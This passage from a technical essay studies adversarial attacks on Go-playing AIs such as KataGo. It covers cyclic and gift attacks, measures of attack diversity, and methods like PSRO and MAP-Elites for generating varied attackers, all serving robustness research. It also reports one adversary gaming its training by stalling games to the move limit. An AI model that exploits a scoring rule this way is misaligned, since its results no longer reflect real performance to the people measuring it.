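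More visits help only if the search explores the right moves and goes far enough ahead. Pelrine noted that in a cyclic attack, unlike a gift attack, the victim's mistake can come almost any number of moves before its loss. An attacker can therefore counter a deeper search by setting up a loss that is further ahead.

An attacker can also draw the victim's search away from the real threat. When Pelrine used the continuous-adversary's attack to beat KataGo, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose. He suspected that this made KataGo less likely to examine the danger to the ring. KataGo still chose the same losing reply in that position with 4,096 visits, eight times as many as in the game.

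How much search helps depends on the attack variant. Search protected v9 much better against the atari- and stall-adversaries than against a9, although all three had trained against victims with at most 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues considered two possible explanations, longer training and starting from an adversary that already beat victims with many visits, but neither fits every case. The stall-adversary started from such an adversary and still failed at high visits.

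Search may even keep training from correcting the mistake. If a victim overrates a ring's safety but its search saves the stones in time, the victim wins the game. The policy head can learn the saving move from the search, but the win doesn't train the value head to rate the ring as less safe. This is plausible given how KataGo learns, but no experiment has measured it.

Search therefore helps explain why the same defence can look strong at one number of visits and weak at another, but not why the network makes mistakes or why those mistakes differ between variants.

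### Has anyone looked inside the networks?

Tseng and colleagues write that what the victims learn does not appear to carry over smoothly from one variant to another. They infer this from win rates, which also depend on whether an adversary can steer a particular victim into positions it misjudges.

Wu found that Leela Zero misjudged cyclic positions just as badly as KataGo, and Pelrine beat it with a cyclic attack when it had 100,000 visits. Yet a member of Wang and colleagues' team reported in the LessWrong discussion that the original adversary won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero. A defended victim could likewise lose less often by avoiding certain positions, without having learned to judge them.

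Interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, could test this more directly. In the same discussion, one researcher said she had studied Leela Zero's policy network but not this attack, and that a group working on a related problem, liberty counting, had made little progress. She thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. Searches have found no published study comparing how a defended Go network represents different variants of the attack.

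The ResTNet researchers came closest, but they studied ladders, in which one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board and distant stones can decide the outcome. They froze each trained network, added a small new output and trained only that output to predict whether the group would escape. The new output could succeed only if the network already contained useful information about ladders. On 166,500 test positions, its predictions were right 59.2 percent of the time for the convolutional network and 80.0 percent for the hybrid.

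They also mapped which points the hybrid's transformer blocks treated as related. In one position, part of the network focused only on the white stones that would survive to the end of the game, though these were spread across the board. This suggests the network can represent whether distant groups are alive. But they chose which maps to show and did not compare variants of the cyclic attack.

Researchers could apply the same method to rings by training a small output to recognise endangered rings from a1 to a5 and testing it on rings from a6 to a9. If it recognised those too, the network would already contain a general signal of danger that its value head fails to use. Success only on the training variants would support Tseng and colleagues' interpretation, though a more complex output might still find a signal that a simple one missed.

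### The missing experiment

Nobody has measured how a victim's robustness to unseen variants depends on the number of variants it trained on. The closest result is that v1 to v4 got steadily better at resisting the continuous-adversary, after which progress stopped. But each of those victims had also trained longer than the one before, so the effects of variety and extra training can't be separated.

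A cleaner experiment would train copies of the same undefended network on k attack variants each, with k set to 1, 2, 4 and 8. Every copy would play the same total number of games against adversaries, so that only the variety changed. The researchers would then test each copy on variants left out of its training and plot the results against k. Using several random selections of variants for each k would reduce the influence of any one attack.

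As k grows, results on unseen variants should improve slowly if the network learns separate exceptions, but rise sharply at some point and stay high if variety forces it to learn a general rule. If the network cannot learn the general rule, its results would level off lower, no matter how large k became. Repeating the experiment with a hybrid network would show whether a different architecture raises that limit.

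A second set of runs could keep k fixed and increase the number of games, to test whether the problem is too few examples or examples that are too similar. Testing the value head without search would show whether the network itself had improved. The test positions should also include safe rings and broken ones, because otherwise a network that treated every ring as endangered would seem to have learned the rule.

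This would not take an unusual amount of compute. Five selections for each of the four values of k would mean training 20 victims. If each took 31 GPU-days, as in an average round of defence for v9, the total would be 620 GPU-days, less than it took to train a9 alone. Training a fresh adversary against each victim would be a harder test and would add about 4,200 GPU-days if each run were as short as the stall-adversary's.

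Researchers already have enough cyclic attacks to start training a victim on some and testing it on others. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. trained a total of 16 cyclic adversaries, including a0 to a9. But all of these were developed from the same early adversary, and some are closely related. Training on a7 and testing on a8, for instance, might reveal little about how a victim would handle a ring of bamboo joints. The experiment should therefore leave whole families of attacks out of training, and its results will depend on how the researchers group the attacks.

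## How can the diversity of a set of attacks be measured?

Researchers must decide which attacks belong to the same family before they can keep whole families out of training. Game records alone are a poor guide, as the stall-adversary's familiar-looking rings showed. Numerical measures of diversity exist, but most come from work on populations of players that learn by playing one another, and *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that they share no consistent definition of diversity.

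Researchers can measure the diversity of a set of attacks by comparing how the attacks play, which opponents they beat, which strategies a mixture of them can produce, or whether a defence against one also stops another. The same set can look diverse by one measure but not by another.

### How the attacks play

Measures of behaviour need only game records. The most literal kind compares how often two strategies reach each position and choose each move there. These frequencies form a strategy's occupancy measure, and *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* defines behavioural diversity as the discrepancy between them. If ρ₁(s, a) is how often the first attack plays move a in position s, as a share of all its moves, and ρ₂(s, a) is the same for the second, one simple discrepancy is

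½ · Σ |ρ₁(s, a) − ρ₂(s, a)|, over all positions s and moves a

This measure is 0 if the attacks play identically and 1 if they never make the same move in the same position. In Go, it would be close to 1 for almost any pair, because games soon reach positions that have never occurred before. Even two batches of games by the same adversary would share little beyond the opening. An attack that starts in the top left corner would also count as completely different from its mirror image in the top right.

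A useful measure therefore has to summarise the games. The heat maps that Tseng and colleagues drew are one such summary, but subtracting one map from another, point by point, would give a small number for the original adversary and the stall-adversary, even though v9 handled them very differently.

Another measure is coverage, which comes from quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computing that looks for many good solutions of different kinds. Researchers choose a few features, divide their possible values into a grid of cells, and record the best solution found in each cell. Coverage is the fraction of cells that contain a solution. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applied such a grid to a football-playing program. The attacks were starting situations that the program handled badly, and the grid had 160 cells, one for each area of the pitch where the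 ball could be.

A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows how the grid was divided. A grid for cyclic attacks might use three sizes of inner group and three locations for the ring, which makes nine cells. Nine attacks, one in each cell, would cover the whole grid. Dividing each feature into six instead would make 36 cells, and the same nine attacks would cover at most a quarter of them.

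The choice of features matters even more. The gift attack involves no ring, so it has no cell in this grid, and a set of attacks could reach full coverage without including it. The stall-adversary would probably share a cell with the original adversary unless the grid included early passes as a feature. Coverage helps find gaps among the kinds of variation that people already know about, such as a corner of the board where no attack has been tried.

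Games add a further problem, because a record depends on both players. In a cyclic attack, the victim places the stones of the ring. One adversary might fill several cells by playing several victims, and different adversaries might fill the same cell because they all faced a victim that tends to build rings in one place. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) make this objection to behaviour coverage in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, since high coverage can come from variety on one side alone.

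Anne and colleagues also tested how useful behaviour is for choosing opponents. In three small games (Pong, a cat chasing a mouse, and two pursuers chasing two evaders), they evolved neural networks for both sides in turn, with 50 members of each generation serving as opponents for the next. One version used an image-recognition network to convert a picture of each whole match into a list of numbers, and chose opponents whose lists differed. Its players were about as good and as varied as those from a version that chose opponents at random. Choosing opponents by their results gave better players in all three games. They concluded that a player's behaviour in one match does not generalise to its matches against other opponents.

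### Whom the attacks beat

Measures of diversity based on results start from a table with a row for each attack and a column for each opponent, like the grid of adversaries and victims from the nine rounds. Two attacks count as different only if they do better or worse against different opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues argued for this approach because they were not interested in players that differ only in how they lose.

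Their measure, effective diversity, uses a table A in which the members of a population play each other. The entry A(i, j) is member i's payoff against member j. It also uses an equilibrium of this table, in which member i has probability p(i):

d = Σ p(i) · p(j) · max(A(i, j), 0), over all pairs i, j

The formula adds up the wins among the members that the equilibrium uses. For rock, paper and scissors, each probability is 1/3 and there are three winning pairings worth 1 each, so d = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change d, because the two copies split the 1/3 probability of scissors. If one member beats all the others, the equilibrium uses only that member, and d is 0.

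Effective diversity suits players that are meant to beat each other, but we can learn little from it about Go adversaries, which are trained only to beat a particular victim. The atari-adversary and the stall-adversary would both play weakly against each other, and we would learn nothing from the result about the mistakes they exploit in v9. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, also object that effective diversity ignores players outside the equilibrium, even though a weak player may have an unusual skill or lead to a stronger player later.

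Their alternative, expected cardinality, compares the rows of the table. Although they define it for players in a population, the same calculation works if the rows are attacks and the columns are victims. It can be worked out by hand for two attacks:

1. Scale each row so that the squares of its entries add up to 1.
2. Multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up the products. This is their similarity, s, which is 1 for identical rows and 0 for unrelated ones.
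3. Imagine drawing a random subset of the attacks by a rule that avoids similar ones. The empty subset has weight 1, each attack alone has weight 1, and the pair has weight 1 − s².
4. Calculate the average size of the subset.

The average size is

(1 + 1 + 2(1 − s²)) / (4 − s²) = (4 − 2s²) / (4 − s²)

Two unrelated attacks score 1. Two identical attacks score 2/3, because the rule never draws both. For larger sets, the weight of a subset is the determinant of its part of the similarity matrix, and the score is the sum of λ/(1 + λ) over the matrix's eigenvalues λ. For two attacks with similarity s, the eigenvalues are 1 + s and 1 − s, so the formula also gives 1 when s = 0 and 2/3 when s = 1.

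The Vendi score, a general-purpose measure of diversity in machine learning, uses the same matrix but is easier to read. It divides the eigenvalues by the number of items n, so that they add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their entropy. If μ = λ/n, the score is

exp(−Σ μ · ln μ)

Two identical attacks score 1 and two unrelated attacks score 2, so the result is an effective number of different attacks.

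| Similarity of the two attacks | Expected cardinality | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.75 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Both measures improve on the rank of the table, which counts the rows that are not combinations of other rows. Perez Nieves and colleagues compare two players who choose rock 99 and 98 percent of the time, respectively, and scissors otherwise. Adding one player to a population that contains the other raises the rank by one, though the two are almost the same, but barely changes the expected cardinality.

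Copies can still distort the scores. With scaled rows, n copies of one attack have an expected cardinality of n/(n + 1), so a hundred copies score 0.99, almost as much as two unrelated attacks. (This exceeds the paper's limit of half the rank for scaled rows. The limit that holds for n attacks and rank r is nr/(n + r).) The Vendi score of identical attacks is always 1, but the score depends on the proportions of different attacks in the set. If a set contains two unrelated attacks, adding eight more copies of one lowers the Vendi score from 2 to 1.38 and raises the expected cardinality from 1 to 1.4. The Vendi score therefore reasonably describes a training set in which the victim meets some attacks more often than others. To count distinct attacks, one should remove the duplicates first.

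Measured diversity also depends on how researchers score wins and losses. Suppose one attack beats victims 1 and 2 but loses to 3 and 4, and another does the opposite. If a win is 1 and a loss is 0, their similarity is 0 and they count as unrelated. If a loss is −1 instead, their similarity is −1 and their expected cardinality is 2/3, the same as for two identical attacks, even though a developer would want a pair in which each attack beats the victims that the other loses to.

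The choice of scale also changes the scores of real attacks. At 4,096 visits, the original cyclic adversary won 97 percent of games against the 2022 network. It would have won practically none against the May 2023 network, since it won none of 400 at 1,600 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 56 percent against the 2022 network and 47 percent against the May 2023 network. If win rates are scored from 0 to 1, the two versions of the adversary have a similarity of 0.77 and a Vendi score of 1.43. On a scale from −1 to 1, the similarity is 0.94 and the Vendi score is 1.15. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only two victims, but even scores from large tables are comparable only if the tables use the same scale.

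Anne and colleagues propose some more direct measures. What they call expertise is the result of the best attack against the opponent that resists the whole set best:

expertise = min over opponents of (max over attacks of the attack's result)

One measure is the adversarial quality-diversity score, which is the smallest number of opponents needed to make every attack in the set lose at least once. The score is 1 if a single opponent can beat all the attacks. A high score means that, for each opponent in the pool, the set contains an attack that works against it.

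With enough visits, v9 beats all nine of the adversaries it trained against, so that set scores 1, the lowest possible value. The low score does not show that the nine attacks were alike, because v9 had trained on every one of them. If the pool contained only the undefended v0, the attacks would never lose, and no number of opponents would be enough to beat them all. The score depends on both the attacks and the pool, so adding a newly defended victim to the pool can change the score even if the attacks stay the same.

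### Which strategies a mixture can produce

A player can mix strategies by choosing between them at random. Balduzzi and colleagues call the set of all mixtures of a table's rows the gamescape. Adding a copy of an existing member does not enlarge the gamescape, and neither does adding a member whose results equal those of some mixture of existing members. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* measures a new member's response diversity by the distance of its results from the gamescape.

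The gamescape consists of results against the opponents in the table, while policy-space measures are based on the strategies themselves. A player who can only mix rock and paper will never play scissors, however many opponents are in the table. One way to measure how much this matters is to calculate the exploitability of the mixture with the best worst-case result. For rock and paper, this mixture is one-third rock and two-thirds paper, and its exploitability is 1/3. Adding scissors lowers the exploitability to 0. Adding a strategy can never raise it, because the old mixtures are still available.

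Scores based on results have no such link to exploitability. Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, X, which earns 2/5 against each of the others. X is optimal, since it never earns less than 0. The table below compares four populations in this game, using the payoffs between each population's own members. Cautious rock plays rock two-thirds of the time and paper and scissors one-sixth each. Cautious paper and cautious scissors favor their own options in the same proportions.

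| Population | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Exploitability of best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious rock, paper and scissors | 1/12 | 0.32 | 2/5 |
| Rock, paper and scissors | 1/3 | 1.50 | 2/5 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors and X | 0 | 2.15 | 0 |

Replacing the cautious players with pure ones quadruples effective diversity and raises expected cardinality nearly fivefold. Exploitability stays the same, however, because every mixture of rock, paper and scissors still loses 2/5 to X. Adding X removes this weakness completely, but effective diversity then falls to 0. X alone is as safe as all four players together, although it scores 0 on both measures. A population can therefore become more diverse by these measures without getting any closer to optimal play.

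Exploitability is the wrong measure for attacks because it describes how well the population itself plays, and a good attack may play terribly. The cyclic adversary loses to beginners, so it is highly exploitable. A copy of KataGo is much harder to exploit, but it would only win about half its games against the original, and those wins would be ordinary ones that would not show how KataGo handles rings.

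Even an unexploitable opponent can make a poor training partner. If a defender trains only against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, its average result is 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to stop playing rock every time. The opponent's exploitability is 0, but a defender that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. A developer needs to know whether the set of attacks contains something close to a best response to the defender that training will produce. That depends on what the defender learns, so the developer cannot work it out from the attacks alone.

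### Whether a defence carries over

A transfer measure makes training part of the test. Researchers train a victim on attack i and see how much this reduces the win rate of attack j. If w₀(j) is attack j's win rate against the undefended victim and wᵢ(j) is its win rate after the training, the share of wins that the defence prevents is

t(i → j) = 1 − wᵢ(j) / w₀(j)

A value of 1 means that training on i stops j completely, and 0 means that it makes no difference. A set is diverse in this sense if most of its values between different attacks are low. The value can change when i and j are swapped. For example, training on a complicated ring of bamboo joints might protect against simple rings but not the other way round. A symmetric similarity score could not show this difference.

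Go provides a good reason to prefer a transfer test. The nine attacks that Tseng and colleagues produced are practically one attack for a human student but several for the networks. Since the purpose is to train networks, a measure should reflect how networks generalise. A transfer test shows this without anyone having to guess which features the networks rely on.

KataGo's December 2023 and May 2024 networks illustrate the calculation, since positions from the continuous- and gift-adversaries entered the training data between them.

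| Attack | Victim's visits | Win rate before | Win rate after | Share of wins prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 4,096 | 65% | 3% | 0.95 |
| Gift | 512 | 91% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Big | 65,536 | 35% | 56% | −0.60 |

The high values for the continuous- and gift-adversaries show that the network learned to stop attacks in its training data. Only the big-adversary tests whether the defence transfers to attacks outside that data, and the defence appears to have made the network more vulnerable to it. But the big-adversary had trained against the May 2024 network until it won most of its games, which partly explains the negative value. The network's other training in those months may also have contributed.

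A fairer test uses attacks that were developed before the defence and kept out of its training. These attacks should clearly beat the undefended victim, because the ratio is undefined when w₀ is 0, as it is for the gift-adversary against the 2022 network. Testing on held-out attacks shows how far the defence generalises, but these attacks cannot adapt as a real attacker can. Training a new adversary against the defended victim shows whether an attacker can get around the defence.

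The result also depends on the victim. A different network might learn more from the same attack, and longer training might change what it learns. The amount of search matters too. The stall-adversary counts as a new attack against v9 at 512 visits, but barely does at 4,096.

Transfer takes more compute to measure than the other kinds of diversity, but not a prohibitive amount. Researchers could train one victim on each of the 16 existing cyclic adversaries and test it against the other 15. If every defence took 31 GPU-days, the average in the nine rounds, training would take about 500 GPU-days, half as much as training a9 alone. The published experiments provide only a small part of these results, because v1 is the only one of the nine defended victims that had trained against a single adversary.

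### Do any of these measures predict robustness?

Feature grids help researchers notice kinds of attack they have not tried, and tables of results show which attacks are redundant against a known group of victims. Transfer is the most relevant measure for deciding whether to add another attack to a training set, because it measures the benefit the developer wants. A developer who needs to know whether the finished victim is safe still has to train new adversaries against it.

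A measure that needs less compute could save much of that work if it reliably predicted how those adversaries would do, but the evidence that any measure does is thin. Perez Nieves and colleagues used tables of results from 28 games to test a training method that rewards expected cardinality. One table contained 888 players from DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar. The method's exploitability was no higher than that of rival methods, and it was close to zero in almost all the games. But the worst opponent in each test was a player already in the table, not one trained against the finished population. The method also rewarded winning, so its success does not show that expected cardinality on its own predicts anything.

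They also tried a game with infinitely many strategies, in which a player picks a point on a plane and does best by staying close to one of seven centres. The method found all seven and reached an exploitability of zero, while two competing methods stopped improving before that. This test is closer to what a developer would want to know, because the possible opponents were not limited to a fixed list. The game is still very different from Go, since its seven centres are visible and nobody knows how many kinds of mistake there are in Go.

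Anne and colleagues found less encouraging results. Besides expertise, they measured a version of coverage based on ranking each player's opponents from the one it does best against to the one it does worst against. In the game of pursuers and evaders, players whose opponents were selected at random had slightly higher coverage than those whose opponents the researchers chose for their varied rankings (55 versus 52 percent for pursuers, 56 versus 55 percent for evaders). But their expertise was lower (0.49 versus 0.58 for pursuers, 0.60 versus 0.76 for evaders). Higher coverage did not mean better answers to the opponents in the pool, let alone to new ones.

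The missing experiment, with victims trained on one, two, four and eight attack variants, could also test these measures. It would need some sets of equal size with different scores, because otherwise a measure might only reflect the number of attacks. If victims trained on sets with a high Vendi score or low transfer were consistently harder for new adversaries to beat, that measure would be a useful guide to which attacks to collect.

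## How can attackers be made more diverse?

A developer can produce more diverse attacks by starting an adversary's training from different weights, changing what the training rewards, or keeping attacks that ordinary training would discard.

### Different starting points

An adversary's starting weights are the easiest thing to change. Tseng and colleagues started two adversaries from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved after 164 of its 2,223 GPU-days of training. This checkpoint could already beat the undefended KataGo network with one visit, but it had not yet settled on a cyclic attack. They started their other adversaries from finished attackers.

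| Adversary | Starting point | Total training (GPU-days) | Attack | Win rate when the victim searches more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Early checkpoint | 1,401 | Cyclic, with bamboo joints | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| Gift | Early checkpoint | 1,865 | Gift | 91% at 512 visits, but does not hold up at high visits |
| Stall | Finished original | 2,434 | Cyclic | 5% at 4,096 visits |
| Big | Adversary that beat the May 2023 network | 3,671 | Cyclic | 56% at 65,536 visits |
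| Continuous | Adversary that beat the May 2023 network | 4,476 | Cyclic | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| a9 | a8 | 7,337 | Cyclic | 42% at 65,536 visits |

The training runs that started from the early checkpoint produced the gift attack and the ring of bamboo joints, while every run that started from a finished cyclic attacker produced another cyclic attack. Starting early seems to allow a new class of attack but does not guarantee one, since the atari-adversary also ended up capturing rings.

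Training is path-dependent when its outcome depends on where it began and what the program happened to learn first. An adversary learns by making small changes to its play and keeping those that win more games. Once it has an attack that sometimes works, refinements of that attack tend to win more games right away, while the first steps towards a different attack would usually lose games. The adversary can therefore get stuck with a mediocre attack. The atari-adversary still leaves many of its stones in atari, as the early checkpoint did. Its win rate levelled off even though a9 shows that a stronger attack on the same victim existed.

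An adversary can also get stuck on something that isn't an attack. The gift-adversary's training games had a limit of 900 moves, after which the software scored the board as it stood. Partway through training, the adversary learned to drag games out to the limit with long ko fights, which might have earned it wins in positions it would have lost if play had continued. After the researchers began to count these games as losses, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 percent. It fell to zero after they made the penalty larger than that for the worst ordinary defeat.

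Starting an adversary from a strong network does not necessarily help it find new attacks. When the researchers started one from a copy of the undefended KataGo network and trained it to beat that same network, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had clearly improved. It might have improved eventually, but a program that already plays well may need more training to discover a strange attack.

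The starting point may also affect whether an attack still works when the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues suspected that an adversary is less likely to end up with a fragile attack if it starts from one that works against a deep search. They also suspected that more training helps. In the table, the three adversaries with the most training are the ones that still work against a deep search. But the original adversary, which attacked a victim without any defence, still worked well after only 2,223 GPU-days of training, and the stall-adversary did not after 2,434. The big- and stall-adversaries both began from finished attackers and had similarly simple schedules, yet only the big-adversary still won against a deep search.

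The researchers ran each combination of starting point and victim only once, so luck could explain some of these differences. Several runs from the same early checkpoint against the same victim would help show how much luck matters. If those runs produced different attacks, a developer could get variety just by repeating the run. Otherwise, the developer would need other starting points or a different kind of search.

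### Responding to a mixture of opponents

In the nine rounds, each victim trained against the latest adversary. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that keeps every player and works out which mixture of them the next player should face. It begins with a single player on each side, which moves at random, and repeats four steps:

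1. Play every member of one side's population against every member of the other's, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each side chooses a member of its population, and find an equilibrium. This gives each side a mixture of its players.
3. For each side, train a new player to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. This is an approximate best response.
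4. Add the new players to the populations.

The method outputs the two populations and the final mixture for each side. Other training schemes are special cases that use a different mixture in the second step. Always using the latest opponent gives iterated training, as in the nine rounds, and weighting all past opponents equally gives fictitious play.

The version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option, X, which earns 2/5 against each of the others, illustrates how PSRO works. Suppose both sides start with rock. The best response is paper, which earns 1, while X would earn only 2/5. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next best response is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is to play each one-third of the time. Against that mixture, X earns 2/5 and the other options earn 0, so PSRO adds X. No response can beat X, so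 the search ends.

| Population | Exploitability of its best mixture |
|---|---|
| Rock | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 2/5 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 2/5 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, X | 0 |

Adding scissors did not make the population safer. PSRO added it because it was the best response to the equilibrium of the table, which left out X.

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, PSRO with exact best responses and an equilibrium mixture eventually reaches an equilibrium of the whole game, but it may have to add every strategy first. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that this guarantee does not extend to other kinds of game. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the table alone, and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO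 with that rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N strategies. They also proved that a different rule, with information about the whole game, could solve some of these games in a few steps.

In Go, the best responses would also be far from exact. PSRO trains them through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that this takes a lot of data and may not find a good response. When the adversaries a5, a6 and a8 got stuck, their victims looked safe, but a9 could beat those victims. PSRO would have the same problem, because the table would look the same whether the search missed an attack or the victim had no weaknesses.

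Filling the table requires test matches for every pairing. Ten players on each side make 100 pairings, and a hundred on each side make 10,000. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these matches as the method's largest use of computation. In Go, training the adversaries would probably take more computation, since one training run requires far more games than a reliable estimate of a win rate.

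Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO may be able to discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train victims to resist them. But their table of results gives some reason to think that plain PSRO would have repeated much of what happened in the nine rounds. Each effective new adversary usually beat all the earlier victims, and the victims usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The attackers' equilibrium would therefore put nearly all its weight on the newest effective adversary, and the next victim would train against that one alone. PSRO would help if a victim forgot an old attack, because the weakness would show up in the table and PSRO would return the attack to the mixture. The victims in the nine rounds did not forget, though, and were instead vulnerable to attacks that nobody had found yet.

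Lanctot and colleagues noted that a player that trains only against an equilibrium mixture gets no practice in parts of the game that the mixture never reaches. They therefore guaranteed every member of the population a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1), where K is the number of earlier players on that side and γ sets how much to explore. With nine earlier players and γ = 0.1, each would appear in at least 1 percent of games. This method keeps old opponents in use but does not create new ones.

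### Paying for difference

A diversity bonus changes the third step of PSRO. The new player no longer tries only to beat the opponents' mixture, since training also rewards it for differing from its own side's existing players. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, choose the player π that maximises

u(π, σ) + λ · min D(π, π′), over all mixtures π′ of the existing players

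Here u(π, σ) is the payoff against the opponents' mixture σ, D measures how differently two players choose their moves, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 0, this is ordinary PSRO. Taking the minimum over all mixtures prevents a player from earning the bonus by switching at random between old strategies.

To calculate D, the method lets the new player play against σ and compares the move probabilities at each position it reaches. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at one position is

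Σ π(m) · ln(π(m) / π′(m)), over all moves m

Suppose an old mixture plays one move 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the new player plays each of them half the time. The divergence between them is 0.51, and it would be 0 if both played each move with the same probability. Searching all the mixtures for the smallest divergence would be slow, so the method samples some of them and uses the smallest it finds.

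Earlier versions of PSRO gave players a bonus for producing different results instead of different moves. Yao and colleagues pointed out that a player can earn this bonus by losing on purpose to opponents that its predecessors beat. They also proved that widening the range of results a population can produce is neither necessary nor sufficient for making its best mixture less exploitable. Widening the set of strategies it can mix is safer, since that cannot make the best mixture more exploitable. A diversity bonus also need not stop PSRO from converging. According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), PSRO still converges when the new players are not best responses, as long as it keeps adding novel ones.

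The bonus worked well in the games that Yao and colleagues tried. Their method reached lower exploitability than the other methods tested on a table of results between 888 StarCraft players and in Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker with six cards. They also tested a version of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, that was too large for them to calculate exploitability exactly, so they had the final players from each method compete. Theirs won 58 percent of games against plain PSRO, and 63 and 64 percent against two other variants. These win rates are encouraging but do not measure the worst case, because none of the opponents had trained to beat the finished player. The best λ was usually above zero but varied from game to game, and they give no rule for choosing it.

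In the game with X, the bonus would not have prevented PSRO's wasted step. When the population contains rock and paper, scissors and X are both entirely new, so they get the same bonus. PSRO still adds scissors first because it has the higher payoff against paper.

Zhang and colleagues select new players by how exploitable the population would be with them added. Their method, Global PSRO, draws several mixtures of the existing players and trains a response to each. For each response, it estimates how exploitable the population's best mixture would be if that response were added, and it keeps the response with the lowest estimate. To make the estimate, it trains an opponent against the best mixture, and it adds that opponent to the population too.

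If training starts from rock, the only possible response is paper. The safest mixture of rock and paper plays rock between 30 and 40 percent of the time, and the strongest reply to that mixture is X. Global PSRO would therefore add paper and X in its first round and never need scissors. Zhang and colleagues report that in larger benchmark games, Global PSRO reached lower exploitability than earlier PSRO methods did with the same amount of play.

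The estimate takes the most compute. In Go, it would mean training at least one new adversary for every candidate defence, and training adversaries is already the slowest step in adversarial training. Global PSRO makes the estimate practical in smaller games by using a single network that represents many players and shares most of what it learns between them. A shared network might also make the players more alike, which would matter more for Go attackers than for a population of poker players.

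### Players whose job is to exploit

DeepMind designed league training for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar. The league contains main agents, which are the players DeepMind wants to make strong, and two kinds of exploiter, which are separate players that search for weaknesses. The training system periodically freezes a copy of each player and adds it to a growing pool of opponents.

Main agents train against themselves and against the frozen copies, and they face a copy more often if it tends to beat them. For example, if copies were chosen in proportion to the square of their win rate, a copy that wins half its games would be chosen 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth. Main exploiters train against the main agents and only need to do well against them, much like an adversary in Go. League exploiters train against the whole pool to find weaknesses that many of its members share.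 Once an exploiter's frozen copy is in the pool, the main agents have to learn to beat it.

Main agents keep their weights throughout, but the system regularly resets exploiters to a network trained on human games. Without these resets, an exploiter would tend to refine its last attack rather than find a different one. The adversaries in the nine Go rounds were never reset this way. Tseng and colleagues trained the atari- and stall-adversaries from other starting points, but used them only to test the finished victim, whereas a league would also have trained the victim against them.

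In this design, exploiters vary because they are reset and because the main agents keep changing. They are not rewarded for being different from one another. If an exploiter finds the same weakness twice, that is still useful because it shows the main agent has not fixed it. But exploiters that restart from the same weights may all overlook the same weakness.

The reset point matters too. Go, like StarCraft, has a large supply of human games to learn from. But the failed run from a copy of KataGo suggests that an exploiter that starts out playing good Go may be slow to find an attack that depends on playing badly. Starting from random weights avoids this problem but takes much more compute. Several early checkpoints from different training runs might be a reasonable compromise.

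### Keeping the best attack of each kind

MAP-Elites is a standard algorithm for quality-diversity search. Its user chooses the features that define a grid, a way to score solutions, and a way to change one solution slightly. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fill some cells of the grid with random solutions.
2. Pick a solution from the grid and change it slightly.
3. Score the new solution and find the cell that matches its features.
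4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there.
5. Go back to step 2.

Each attack competes only with others in its own cell. A new kind of attack that wins 5 percent of games can therefore survive even if a refined attack in another cell wins 90 percent, whereas ordinary training would have dropped it. Later changes may improve the weak attack or turn it into a strong one in a neighbouring cell.

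Searching by small random changes works best when such changes are often useful and each result is quick to test. It is poorly suited to evolving a whole Go adversary, because random changes to the adversary's weights would mostly damage its play, and each test would take many games against a victim that uses search. Searching for positions is more practical. A position is easy to alter by moving a few stones, and one evaluation by the victim may be enough to reveal a mistake.

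Samvelyan took this route with MADRID, the search that used the 160-cell grid of a football pitch. It tests TiZero, a program that plays in Google's research football simulator. The grid also has a dimension for the reference policy, another player used for comparison. At each step, MADRID takes a stored situation, changes it slightly and has both TiZero and the reference policy play on from there. It scores the new situation by regret, which is how much better the reference policy does than TiZero. If the new situation has higher regret than the one stored in its cell, it replaces it.

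Scoring by regret excludes hopeless situations. If TiZero is about to concede a goal that nobody could prevent, the reference does no better and the regret is zero. The same approach would suit Go, where a lost position is not evidence of a mistake. The reference could be KataGo with far more visits, or a person who knows how to save a ring. With a person as the reference, the score would be close to the definition of human-robustness, which depends on whether a person could have done better at some point in the game. However, a reference with the same blind spot as the victim would miss the same mistakes, and extra visits do not always remove KataGo's blind spot.

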